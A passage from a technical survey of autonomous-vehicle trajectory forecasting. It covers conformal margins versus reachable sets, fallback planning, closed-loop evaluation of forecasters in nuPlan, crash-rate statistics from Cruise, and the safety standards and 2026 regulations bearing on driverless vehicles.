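A conformal margin is usually much smaller than a reachable set. In Chang and Ahmed's test, the largest correction was under 4 metres for four-second paths. The reachable set for a car that can accelerate at 8 m/s² is a circle with a radius of 64 metres after four seconds. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first corrects a clearance and the second bounds a position, but the difference is large enough to matter. A better forecaster also shrinks a conformal margin but doesn't change the size of a reachable set.

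A drawback of conformal margins is that they allow failures by design. Even when the method works as intended, one forecast in twenty may miss by more than a 95 per cent margin, with no limit on the size of the error. The method also doesn't detect when traffic stops resembling the calibration set. A reachable set has no built-in failure rate. As long as its limits hold, it contains even behaviour that nobody has recorded, such as a cyclist's first swerve at a new junction.

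When a reachable set fails, investigators can name the assumption that was false, such as the speed cap. A conformal margin's failure is harder to explain, because a miss may be one of the permitted 5 per cent or a sign that the calibration data no longer fit. But a reachable set comes with no estimate of how often its assumptions fail. An engineer would have to count speeding drivers and wrong-way cyclists, which again takes many recordings when violations are rare.

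Both methods start from an estimate of where people are now. Engineers can include tracking errors in a conformal margin by calibrating on the vehicle's own noisy tracks, but a margin around a forecast does not protect someone the vehicle has not detected. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range* starts its sets from a range of possible positions and speeds, so a planner can also use them for a car that might be hidden behind a parked van.

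### A learned forecast with a reachable-set fallback

A planner doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of prediction. It can follow the learned forecast as long as it always has an escape that does not depend on it. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) repeats three steps:

1. Make a "hopeful" plan for what other road users will probably do.
2. Check whether, after the next step of that plan, the vehicle would still have a fallback path that avoids every position the others could reach.
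3. If so, take the step and store the fallback. If not, carry out the fallback stored at the previous step.

If the vehicle starts with a safe fallback and the reachable sets are large enough to contain the actual motion of other road users, it will always have a safe fallback, because it only takes steps that preserve one. In practice, the method uses traffic rules to limit the sets, so the guarantee also depends on other road users obeying those rules.

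Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h, and the nearest part of the road the cyclist could reach is 40 metres ahead. Emergency braking at 7 m/s² takes 14 metres, and the vehicle covers another 1.4 metres between plans. It can keep its speed for about 25 metres, or 1.8 seconds, before braking. By then the cyclist may have turned or ridden past the junction. If the forecast gives a 30 per cent probability of a turn, the planner can slow down early and avoid an emergency stop. A poor forecast would make the ride less comfortable, but the vehicle could still stop in time.

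Several designs share this structure. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each driving behaviour produces a planned path and a fail-safe path, and a separate check compares the fail-safe path with the worst-case positions of other road users. *SanDRA* (2025), which uses a language model to choose manoeuvres, uses ordinary forecasts for interaction and reachable sets for safety.

The fallback also has to end somewhere safe. In Cruise's left-turn crash, the middle of the junction was not a safe place to stop. *SanDRA* requires a final state that stays safe indefinitely. On a motorway, this could mean following the car ahead under a cruise controller that has been proved correct. Such a state may be harder to find in a city.

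Two other designs are meant to use the cautious option less often. The planner in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) learns reachable sets during the drive. This can make the vehicle less hesitant, but a driver who has braked gently so far may still brake hard. The planner in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) uses conformal margins in familiar conditions and switches to a fallback controller in unfamiliar ones. It has to recognise unfamiliar conditions in time, which runtime monitors still do unreliably.

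## Testing forecasts by the driving they produce

The harm a wrong forecast does depends on the planner as well as the forecaster. Displacement error is measured in an *open-loop test*, which compares forecasts with recordings without a planner acting on the forecasts. In a *closed-loop test*, a planner uses the forecasts to drive, usually in a simulator, so an error can lead to a collision or a needless stop.

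### One metre towards the vehicle or away from it

Suppose the ego vehicle is about to overtake a cyclist, and its current path would leave a gap of 0.8 metres. The planner stays on this path only if the forecast gap is at least 1.5 metres.

| Forecast position of the cyclist | Forecast gap | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8 m | Moves over |
| 1 m too close to the vehicle's path | None | Brakes hard |
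| 1 m too far from the vehicle's path | 1.8 m | Passes 0.8 m from the cyclist |

Both wrong forecasts have a displacement error of 1 metre, but the first causes needless braking and the second leads to a dangerously close pass. If the cyclist were on the far side of a wide road, neither error would matter.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, proposed giving more weight to errors that affect the plan. Like Farid and colleagues' runtime monitor, their method uses a planning cost that rises when others come close. For each road user $a$, it calculates how much the cost would change if the forecast position moved slightly. This sensitivity is $g_a$ for the forecast path and $g_a^*$ for the recorded one. If $e_a$ is the displacement error, the weighted error over $A$ road users is

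$$\frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A}\bigl(1+\max(0,\ g_a-g_a^*)\bigr)\,e_a.$$

In their example, another vehicle approaches head-on, and two forecasts miss its path by the same distance. The sensitivity is 0.90 for the forecast that veers into the ego vehicle's path, 0.21 for the one that veers away, and 0.57 for the true path. The forecast that veers into the ego vehicle's path therefore gets a weight of 1.33, and the other gets a weight of 1.

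This formula penalises false alarms but gives no extra weight to a forecast that misses a danger. In the overtaking example, it would probably weight the forecast that led to the close pass like an ordinary error. Using the absolute difference between the sensitivities would give the two head-on forecasts nearly equal weights, 1.33 and 1.36.

The cost function should not come from one planner, because the score would then favour forecasters whose output suits that planner. In *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021), the same researchers instead learned a cost from human driving in 128 nuScenes scenes. They found that the most probable paths from the forecaster Trajectron++ were most accurate for the vehicles that mattered most to the plan. Distance was a poor substitute for sensitivity, since the people nearest the vehicle were often on the pavement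 and did not affect its plan. The researchers did not test in either paper whether forecasters that do better on the weighted scores produce better driving.

*Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* (Herman, Wagner and colleagues, 2020) reduces the task to predicting whether a pedestrian will be inside the vehicle's comfort zone, which covers the next 3 seconds of its path. The 3-second limit is based on 2,238 recorded crossings in front of human drivers, in which the median of the smallest time gap between car and pedestrian was 2.84 seconds. The score is the share of true entries into the zone that the forecaster correctly predicts at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 10 per cent for forecasts 3 seconds ahead.

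In an invented test scene, a pedestrian might cross the road or stay on the pavement. The true distribution had an average displacement error of 3.22 metres, worse than the 2.64 metres for a forecast with only one possibility. The comfort-zone score correctly ranked the true distribution higher, at 0.298 against 0.197. It also gave 0.298 to a forecast that was wrong only about movement along the pavement, which is reasonable if that movement can't affect the vehicle.

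A newer proposal changes the score with the scene. Da, Isele and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, argue that accuracy matters most on a quiet motorway, while at a busy junction the planner needs a wide range of possible paths. A small network estimates the probability $P_c$ that the scene is critical, and the score is

$$P_c\,D-(1-P_c)\,E,$$

where $D$ measures how widely the forecast paths spread and $E$ is the displacement error.

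One study ran three learned forecasters with the same planner in 9,059 nuScenes scenes and calculated the correlation between each measure of forecast quality and a driving score for safety, comfort and efficiency. It reversed the sign of the displacement error, so a useful measure should correlate positively with the driving score.

| Measure | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement error, sign reversed | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
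| Spread alone | −0.59 | 0.61 | −0.59 |
| Combined score | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Only the combined score correlates positively with driving quality for all three, and it accounts for just 3 to 7 per cent of the variation in driving. In the first row, larger errors go with better driving. Speed is a likelier cause than the errors themselves, because forecasts on fast roads miss by more metres and the vehicle also scores better there for efficiency. These correlations compare scenes driven with the same forecaster, so they don't show which forecaster an engineer should choose. The combined score's formula also subtracts metres from square metres, so the balance between accuracy and spread depends on the units.

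### The same forecasters with two planners

Bouzidi and colleagues connected forecasting models to two kinds of planner and ran the combined systems in the nuPlan driving simulator. The simpler planner uses only the most probable path for each road user. The contingency planner prepares separate plans for different forecast paths but requires all the plans to start identically. For the cyclist who might turn left, both plans might begin by slowing slightly, then one continues and the other brakes. The vehicle carries out only the shared start before it plans again.

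Most recorded driving is too uneventful to test this, so they selected 50 scenes in which the ego vehicle and another road user were due at the same point at nearly the same time. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their distances from that point and $v_1$ and $v_2$ their speeds, the difference

$$\left|\frac{d_1}{v_1}-\frac{d_2}{v_2}\right|$$

had to fall to 3 seconds or less at some moment. Each scene lasts 15 seconds and includes situations such as merging, lane changes and pedestrian crossings. The other road users follow their recorded paths.

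The error in the table is the minADE in metres with six modes, measured during these drives. The driving score runs from 0 to 1, and a scene scores 0 if the vehicle causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. "Mini" versions are smaller networks of the same design.

| Forecaster | Error | Simple planner: collisions | Simple planner: score | Contingency planner: collisions | Contingency planner: score |
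|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded future | 0 | 12% | 0.746 | 2% | 0.881 |
| MTR | 0.94 | 12% | 0.697 | 8% | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 | 16% | 0.697 | 2% | 0.850 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 | 14% | 0.654 | 6% | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.88 | 10% | 0.693 | 4% | 0.836 |
| AutoBot | 1.07 | 14% | 0.585 | 8% | 0.790 |
| AutoBot-Mini | 1.18 | 14% | 0.580 | 4% | 0.805 |
| Kinematic (one path / six paths) | 2.93 / 1.52 | 18% | 0.697 | 4% | 0.748 |

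With the contingency planner, MTR-Mini scored best of the learned models, although it has 86 per cent fewer parameters than MTR. Wayformer was the most accurate but came second. With the simple planner, and excluding the recorded future, the kinematic forecaster tied for the best score even though it ignores the map and all other traffic.

The first row helps to separate forecasting failures from planning failures. The recorded future is a perfect forecast here, because the other road users follow it whatever the ego vehicle does. The simple planner still had collisions in six of the 50 scenes. A better forecaster could not have prevented them, so the cause must lie in the planner, the vehicle's control or the replay.

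Engineers can use the same substitution to investigate a single crash in a replayed scene. If the crash no longer happens when the planner receives the recorded future instead of the forecast, the forecast's error contributed to the crash, though the forecast may still have been plausible.

The contingency planner scored 0.135 higher than the simple planner even with the recorded future, when there was only one path to prepare for. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute its better results largely to its use of several modes, but other differences between the planners must explain much of the gain. With the learned forecasters, the contingency planner also drove more slowly, at 8.1 to 8.4 metres per second, against 8.9 to 9.6 for the simple one.

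### How little 50 scenes can separate

With 50 scenes, each collision changes the rate by 2 percentage points. MTR-Mini's 2 per cent with the contingency planner is one collision, and MTR's 8 per cent is four. Even if MTR also crashed in the scene where MTR-Mini did, their results differ in only three scenes. If the two models were equally good, the same model would still do better in all three one time in four.

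One collision in 50 scenes is compatible with a true collision rate anywhere from nearly zero to about 11 per cent, and four collisions with a rate from about 2 to 19 per cent. Telling a true rate of 2 per cent from one of 8 per cent with reasonable reliability would take roughly 200 scenes per forecaster.

The scores have the same problem. One collision can lower the average by up to 0.02, which is more than MTR-Mini's lead of 0.013 over Wayformer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can be made much smaller without ruining the driving, but weak evidence that the smaller network drives better. Bigger differences, such as AutoBot's poor scores with the simple planner, deserve more weight.

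### Temporal consistency

AutoBot may have scored poorly because its forecasts fluctuated. Suppose a forecaster gives the cyclist a 52 per cent chance of going straight and a 48 per cent chance of turning left, then reverses the figures a tenth of a second later. The forecast distribution has hardly changed, but a planner that uses only the most probable path switches from driving on to braking, and may switch back a moment later. A contingency planner receives both paths each time, so it matters much less which one is more probable.

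*Temporal consistency* is the agreement between successive forecasts for the same future moment. If $\hat y_{s|t}$ is the position forecast at step $t$ for a later step $s$, and $v_t$ is the road user's speed, Bouzidi and colleagues measure the inconsistency as

$$\frac{\lVert \hat y_{s|t}-\hat y_{s|t+1}\rVert}{v_t}.$$

The average was 5.46 for AutoBot and 6.13 for AutoBot-Mini, against 2.6 to 3.2 for the other four learned forecasters. Dividing by speed makes small changes count heavily for slow road users, so these values are more useful for ranking the forecasters than for judging how far their forecasts jumped. With the simple planner, less consistent forecasters tended to score worse. But AutoBot also assigned poorer probabilities, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of consistency.

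A perfectly consistent forecaster can still be a poor one. The constant-velocity forecast was among the most consistent in the test, at 1.08, because it depends only on the road user's own motion. A good forecast should change abruptly when a cyclist starts to turn. Engineers therefore need to separate changes caused by new evidence from those caused by noise or by two outcomes being almost equally likely.

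The same problem arises in systems without a separate forecaster. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) notes that fluctuations in an end-to-end system's planned path can destabilise the vehicle's steering and speed control.

### Errors on recordings and errors while driving

An earlier study, *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023), found only a weak link between temporal consistency and driving. It tested eight forecasters with two planners in a simulator where other road users react. One planner looks only a short time ahead, and the other takes uncertainty into account. Either feature could make a planner less sensitive to fluctuations in the most probable path, which may explain the disagreement with Bouzidi and colleagues.

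They mainly asked why a forecaster's accuracy on recordings is such a poor predictor of how well a vehicle drives with it. They measured each forecaster's displacement error twice, once on a fixed set of recordings from the simulator and once while the ego vehicle was driving in the simulator using its forecasts. The second error differs from the first because each forecaster makes the ego vehicle behave differently, and other road users respond to that behavior.

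With the short-range planner, forecast error on recordings did not correlate with driving performance, but error during driving did, at about −0.77. With the other planner, the correlation was about +0.65 on recordings, meaning that less accurate forecasters were associated with better driving, and about −0.51 during driving. Tran and colleagues conclude that this "dynamics gap" accounts for 77.0 and 70.3 per cent of the mismatch between accuracy and driving performance.

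On its own, allowing for several modes closed 70 per cent of the mismatch with the short-range planner. That figure and the 77 per cent add up to more than 100, so the percentages are not shares of a whole. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a smoothly driven vehicle may disturb traffic less and so make it easier to forecast. Eight forecasters is also a small sample for estimating a correlation.

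Computing time made a large difference to driving scores in the same study. The planner that handles uncertainty runs the forecaster many times for each decision, so a slow forecaster leaves it less time to search for a good plan. The table compares driving scores at normal speed with scores when the simulator ran about 30 times slower than real time.

| Forecaster | Time per forecast | Score in real time | Score with the simulator slowed |
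|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| LSTM, a simple network | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| Social nearest neighbour | 248 ms | 0.530 | 0.677 |

Constant velocity was clearly the best of these four methods in real time, but its advantage over the two networks disappeared with enough computing time. Faster hardware would reduce the effect of slow forecasting, which also matters less for planners that need only one forecast per cycle. An open-loop accuracy score does not measure this effect.

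### Scores for planners, and why they don't transfer

Closed-loop tests are slow and their results vary between runs, so researchers look for quicker tests whose scores predict closed-loop results. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results from two benchmarks. NAVSIM checks a four-second plan for the ego vehicle against recorded traffic. Bench2Drive has the system drive 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where other road users react.

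NAVSIM combines its checks as

$$N\times R\times\frac{5T+2C+5P}{12},$$

where $N$ stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, $R$ for staying on the drivable area, $T$ for keeping a safe time to collision, $C$ for comfort and $P$ for progress.

Across eight systems with results on both benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.90. Across seven systems, the ordinary distance between the planned and recorded paths had a rank correlation of −0.36 with a different version of the driving score, which was not statistically significant. The negative sign was expected, since a lower distance should go with a better score, but the relationship was weak.

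With only eight systems, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1. Much of the 0.90 correlation also comes from the three systems that rank lowest on both benchmarks. Among the five with the highest NAVSIM scores, the correlation falls to 0.6. NAVSIM is thus more reliable for identifying a poor system than for choosing between good ones. The same system's score can also vary by about 5 points between Bench2Drive runs, and several of the gaps between the eight systems are smaller than that.

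The clearest mismatch was SafeDrive, which ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to SafeDrive's caution, arguing that Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. This is doubtful because, in their data, SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the systems that moved ahead of it on Bench2Drive, and the version of the Bench2Drive score they used for these eight systems reports slow driving separately.

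This comparison concerns planners and end-to-end systems, so it doesn't validate any score for forecasters. NAVSIM scores the ego vehicle's planned path, whereas a forecaster predicts where others might go. To get comparable evidence, researchers would have to run many forecasters with the same planner and check whether a plan-weighted score predicts the driving results.

Planners also still show a gap between open-loop and closed-loop results. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a closed-loop test of 28 kinds of safety-critical events in which the best of 20 learned systems succeeded in 62 per cent of cases, against 81 per cent for a rule-based planner. Better open-loop scores did not reliably lead to better closed-loop results.

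Open-loop accuracy can still be useful within one family of models, such as the one that Baniodeh and colleagues scaled up. But Wang and colleagues point out that the link between forecast error and failures in simulated driving does not hold across different designs, which a company choosing a forecaster would need to compare.

### Replayed road users

The simplest closed-loop simulation replays the recorded paths of all road users except the ego vehicle. Bouzidi and colleagues used replay because it makes the comparison between forecasters fair, since all of them face the same traffic. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026), which tests forecasts of the ego vehicle's own path, also used replay, because results with reactive traffic would depend partly on the simulator's forecaster.

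But replayed road users don't react. Suppose the ego vehicle enters a junction one second earlier than the human driver did. A real driver on the crossing road would probably brake, but the replayed car carries on and hits the ego vehicle. Replay can also make aggressive driving look safe. Wang and colleagues give the example of a lane change close in front of another car. The replayed car holds its recorded course, whereas a real driver might brake suddenly or swerve.

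Replay therefore leaves out the reactions that Tran and colleagues identified as the main reason open-loop accuracy differs from driving performance. It also can't properly test forecasters that take the ego vehicle's plan as an input, an approach that *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* recommends. The recorded road users were reacting to the human driver's path. If the planner chooses a different path, a correct forecast of how people would respond will count as an error.

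### Simulated road users who react

nuPlan also offers vehicles that react, controlled by a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). They follow the centre of their lane and adjust their speed to the vehicle ahead. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, pedestrians and cyclists don't react even in this mode, because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. The benchmark therefore can't show how a pedestrian would respond to a vehicle that hesitates.

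In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) point out that IDM vehicles ignore anyone in the next lane. They don't make room for a vehicle trying to merge, and they brake too hard once it has merged. Hagedorn and colleagues replaced the IDM vehicles with ones controlled by SMART, a learned traffic model, and retested 14 planners. Nearly all the overall scores fell, and some rankings changed. But many planners did better in lane changes and turns, where the learned vehicles interacted with them more realistically.

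*nuPlan-R* (2025) used a different learned traffic model and obtained a different pattern. On a random set of scenes, the scores out of 100 were:

| Driver of the ego vehicle | With IDM traffic | With learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 75.86 | 94.25 |
| IDM planner | 72.42 | 70.75 |
| Diffusion-Planner, a learned planner | 83.21 | 88.46 |

The learned planner scored 7 points higher than the recorded human with IDM traffic, but almost 6 points lower with learned traffic. The human's driving was identical in both tests, so the 18-point change in the human's score came entirely from the simulated traffic. The scoring rules can also bias the results. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) found that some nuPlan rules give higher scores for driving closer to the human recording, which lowers the score of a planner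 that drives differently but equally well.

Learned traffic may be more realistic, but its movements are themselves forecasts. SMART repeatedly predicts each vehicle's next movement from the recent past and the map, as a motion forecaster does. *ReactSim-Bench* (June 2026), a benchmark for simulated traffic, tests models as traffic simulators, including the forecaster MTR. In its 2,636 scenarios, the ego vehicle departs from its recorded path, and the benchmark checks whether the simulated vehicles respond without colliding or leaving the road. A good result shows that they can avoid a crash, but real drivers sometimes fail to, so traffic that always makes way would hide dangerous driving by the ego vehicle.

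Errors in the simulated traffic can also hide errors in the forecaster under test. Suppose 2 per cent of cyclists at a junction turn left without slowing down, but the training recordings contain no such turns. A forecaster trained on those recordings may give the turn almost no probability, and a traffic model trained on them may never produce it. About 200 of every 10,000 real cyclists would then turn this way but no simulated ones would, so the forecasts would look excellent in simulation.

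The way engineers run the traffic model can make this worse. Hagedorn and colleagues had SMART output the most probable movement at every step to make the tests repeatable. This removes most of the unlikely behaviour the model had learned. Drawing movements at random according to their probabilities would restore some of it, but each planner would then need many more runs.

Training the traffic model on different recordings from the forecasting model makes the two less likely to have the same gaps, though both sets of recordings may still lack the same rare behaviour. Engineers can also script sudden turns, but the simulated collision rate then depends on how often they include them.

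## Arguing that a forecast-based vehicle is safe enough

A company that wants to run vehicles without drivers has to judge whether its results from recordings, simulators and test drives show that the risk is acceptable. Serious failures are rare, so even a large crash-free mileage, seemingly the most direct evidence, leaves their true rate very uncertain.

### One crash in 123,560 turns

Cruise counted one crash like the one in June 2022 in over 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic, according to its filing, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022).

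Suppose such crashes happen independently, and let $\lambda$ be the number to expect in that many turns. The probability of exactly $x$ crashes is then $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^x/x!$. At the lower end of a 95 per cent interval, there was only a 2.5 per cent chance of one or more crashes. At the upper end, there was only a 2.5 per cent chance of one or none:

$$1-e^{-\lambda_{\text{low}}}=0.025,\qquad e^{-\lambda_{\text{high}}}(1+\lambda_{\text{high}})=0.025.$$

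The solutions are 0.025 and 5.57 crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one crash in 4.9 million turns to one in 22,000. A fleet that made 1,000 such turns a day would crash about once in 13 years at the lower rate and once every three weeks at the higher.

Even this interval doesn't account for how Cruise chose what to count. Cruise made that choice after the crash, and counting every crash that followed a wrong forecast would have given a different rate.

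Cruise released new software 33 days after the crash and concluded that the scenario would not recur. Its fix for the articulated bus took two days. Mileage can't confirm a fix that quickly. If the true rate were one crash in 123,560 turns and the update changed nothing, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of no crash in the next 123,560 turns. Ruling out that rate at the usual 5 per cent significance level takes about 370,000 turns without a crash.

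That calculation treats the old rate as known, although it rests on a single crash. If the update changed nothing, the crash could equally well have happened on any turn before or after it. With $m$ crash-free turns after the update, the chance that the one crash fell in the earlier period is

$$\frac{123{,}560}{123{,}560+m},$$

which drops to 5 per cent only when $m$ reaches about 2.35 million. Cruise would have needed 19 times its earlier number of turns, all without such a crash.

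Frequent software updates make it harder to show that a vehicle is safe enough. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a continuous cycle of retraining and testing. If a type of crash had never occurred in 200 million miles, we could be 95 per cent confident that its rate was below one in 67 million miles, provided that the vehicles had driven the same way throughout. Miles driven on older software count as evidence for the current version only if the updates did not make the relevant behaviour worse.

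A company can also stop its cars from making the maneuver that went wrong, as Cruise did with these left turns until the update. This measure needs no statistical confirmation, because a car that doesn't make these turns can't crash while making one.

### Testing the encounter directly

Most left turns provide no evidence about Cruise's fault, because no speeding car approaches in a right-turn lane. Suppose one turn in 1,000 involves such a car. Cruise's vehicles would then have met about 124 of them and crashed once. In general, the risk per turn is a sum over the kinds of encounter $s$:

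$$P(\text{crash})=\sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{crash}\mid s).$$

Engineers can estimate $P(s)$, how often each encounter occurs, from recordings of ordinary traffic, and how often it ends in a crash from simulations. If they simulate 10,000 random variants of this encounter, with different speeds, distances and decisions by the other driver, and none ends in a crash, the crash probability per encounter is below 3 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. Since the encounter occurs in one in 1,000 turns, it causes fewer than one crash per 3.3 million turns. Showing this by road testing, at the same confidence, would take 10 million turns without a crash.

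The saving depends on two assumptions. The first is that the engineers have correctly estimated how common such cars are. If the cars are ten times as common as estimated, the risk is also ten times as high. The second is that simulated drivers go straight or turn about as often as real ones, which a simulator trained on the same recordings as the forecaster may not reproduce. Replaying the original crash tests only one variant, so the new software could pass and still fail when the other car is slightly slower.

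Engineers collect such encounters in a *scenario library* and rerun them on each new version of the software. This helps catch fixes that cause problems in other encounters, such as a change that makes the forecaster predict danger more often, so that the vehicle brakes unnecessarily.

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out 12 criteria that Waymo uses when it decides whether to release new software. Four of them bear closely on forecasts:

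- **Collision avoidance:** Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users start and compares the outcomes with those of a reference driver. One reference it uses is a model of an unimpaired human whose eyes are on the conflict.
- **Predicted collision risk:** Waymo combines real and simulated collisions and near misses into rates per million miles, then compares them with human rates at each level of severity.
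- **Impeded progress:** Waymo measures improper stops and slowing, which an overcautious forecast can cause.
- **High severity:** Waymo assesses how many of the foreseeable high-injury scenarios its tests cover, and how often new ones turn up.

The collision avoidance test starts from a conflict that someone else has created. If the reference driver only reacts from that point, a vehicle gains little in the comparison by anticipating the conflict, even though anticipating conflicts is much of a forecaster's purpose.

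The last criterion is coverage, or how much of what happens on the road the library contains. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind at about $n_1/N$, where $n_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once among $N$ encounters. If 40 kinds appear just once among 10,000 encounters, the chance is about 0.4 per cent. The result depends on how finely engineers divide the kinds, because broad categories make a library look more complete than it is. The estimate also does not measure how dangerous the missing kinds are.

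### From test results to a safety case

A *safety case* organises this evidence. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, defines it as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. *SACE* (2022, updated July 2026), the University of York's guide to safety cases for autonomous systems, describes engineers building the safety case as they develop the system.

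The argument breaks one large claim into smaller ones until engineers can support each with evidence. For left turns, part of a safety case might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast gives both paths a fair probability when a speeding car approaches in a right-turn lane | Calibration over recorded encounters of this kind | Too few recordings |
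| The planner leaves room for the less likely path | Closed-loop tests in which the car goes straight | Simulated drivers who brake too readily |
| The vehicle can avoid a crash even if the forecast is wrong | Tests with deliberately wrong forecasts | No safe place to stop in the junction |
| The library contains the important kinds of encounter | Rate at which new kinds turn up | Categories that are too broad |
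| The claims stay true after release | Monitoring of crashes and near misses | New software or changing traffic |

Only the first claim is about the quality of the forecast. The stronger the third claim, the less the first one matters, which is why some designs have a fallback based on reachable sets. If a vehicle needs the forecast to brake in time, the first claim needs strong evidence.

Engineers also have to check whether failures are independent when they combine failure rates. Suppose the forecast is dangerously wrong in one encounter in 1,000, and the fallback fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, they happen together once in a million encounters. But if 5 per cent of the forecast failures come from a missed detection that also disables the fallback, they happen together about once in 20,000 encounters, some 50 times as often.

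Near misses can give earlier warning than crashes because there are more of them. A European Commission paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, tested simple warning measures on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 88.3 per cent, which is unsurprising because vehicles about to collide are usually close together.

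*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) set out a layered approach to Waymo's hazards. In the 2025 paper, Favarò and colleagues write that nobody can currently calculate a total risk from such different sources, so Waymo considers several kinds of evidence together instead of combining them into one number. That is a fair description of the problem, but the paper gives no numerical targets, so an outsider can't tell from it how good a result has to be before Waymo approves a release.

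### What the standards ask

Three industry standards cover different parts of the argument. ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, software can run as its engineers intended and still forecast that a car will turn when it goes straight. Under the standard, developers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting the vehicle's use, and they test to find unknown hazardous ones. They then have to justify accepting the risk that remains.

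IEEE 2846, also from 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has to include for a set of common situations. One example is how hard another vehicle might brake. The standard doesn't set the values, so a company that follows it has to choose limits for an oncoming car's motion and decide whether 40 mph in a 25 mph zone is reasonably foreseeable.

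UL 4600 covers the safety case as a whole. It was first published in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. It lists many topics that developers must address, including the prediction of other road users' behaviour, and it calls for independent assessment. It does not set a score that a forecaster must reach.

### The rules in 2026

Regulators have moved towards the same approach. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a separate agreement that includes the United States.

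Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Under a notification dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027.

Minutes on GlobalAutoRegs record that both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict tests with pass marks. The vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' proposed *ADS guidance and interpretation document* favours no single method for this comparison and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. In September 2026, a British paper listed requirements in the rules that had no matching assessment method, and vice versa.

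NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries in the second agreement are expected to start bringing some or all of the technical regulation into national law, or to explain in writing why they can't. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may cover safety cases. The comment period runs until July 2027. The NTSB (2021) complained that under earlier voluntary guidance, companies did not have to submit safety self-assessments and NHTSA had no process for judging whether they were adequate.

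Britain's draft comes closest to mentioning forecasts. The third of ten safety principles proposed in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation published in June, is that vehicles should "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively". The consultation sets no measure for this. The government also decided against a numerical safety target, partly because small early fleets could not produce enough data to show whether they had met it.

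Another British principle is that human driving data, including data used for comparisons, should represent local drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. This makes sense for judging how the automated vehicle drives, but it would be a bad way to choose test data for a forecaster, because it would exclude the speeding drivers that the forecaster most needs to anticipate.

None of these standards or rules sets a test specifically for forecasts. A limit on displacement error would be a poor test, because accuracy on recordings doesn't reliably predict how well a vehicle drives. A more useful rule would require companies to identify the situations in which the vehicle depends on a forecast to avoid a crash, and to show that the forecast's probabilities are calibrated in those situations. Tests of driving can also have gaps. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) criticised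 a draft of the EU's approval tests for concentrating on other vehicles and paying too little attention to pedestrians and cyclists.

### Driving models with no separate forecast

Developers of some end-to-end models could not meet a calibration requirement, because their models give no probabilities for what other road users will do. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes an industry shift towards end-to-end models and includes Tesla's recent software as an example.

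Waymo opposes relying on end-to-end models alone. In August 2026, it argued that engineers struggle to understand how such a model reaches its decisions. Waymo's vehicles have a separate layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety standard at the scale at which it operates.

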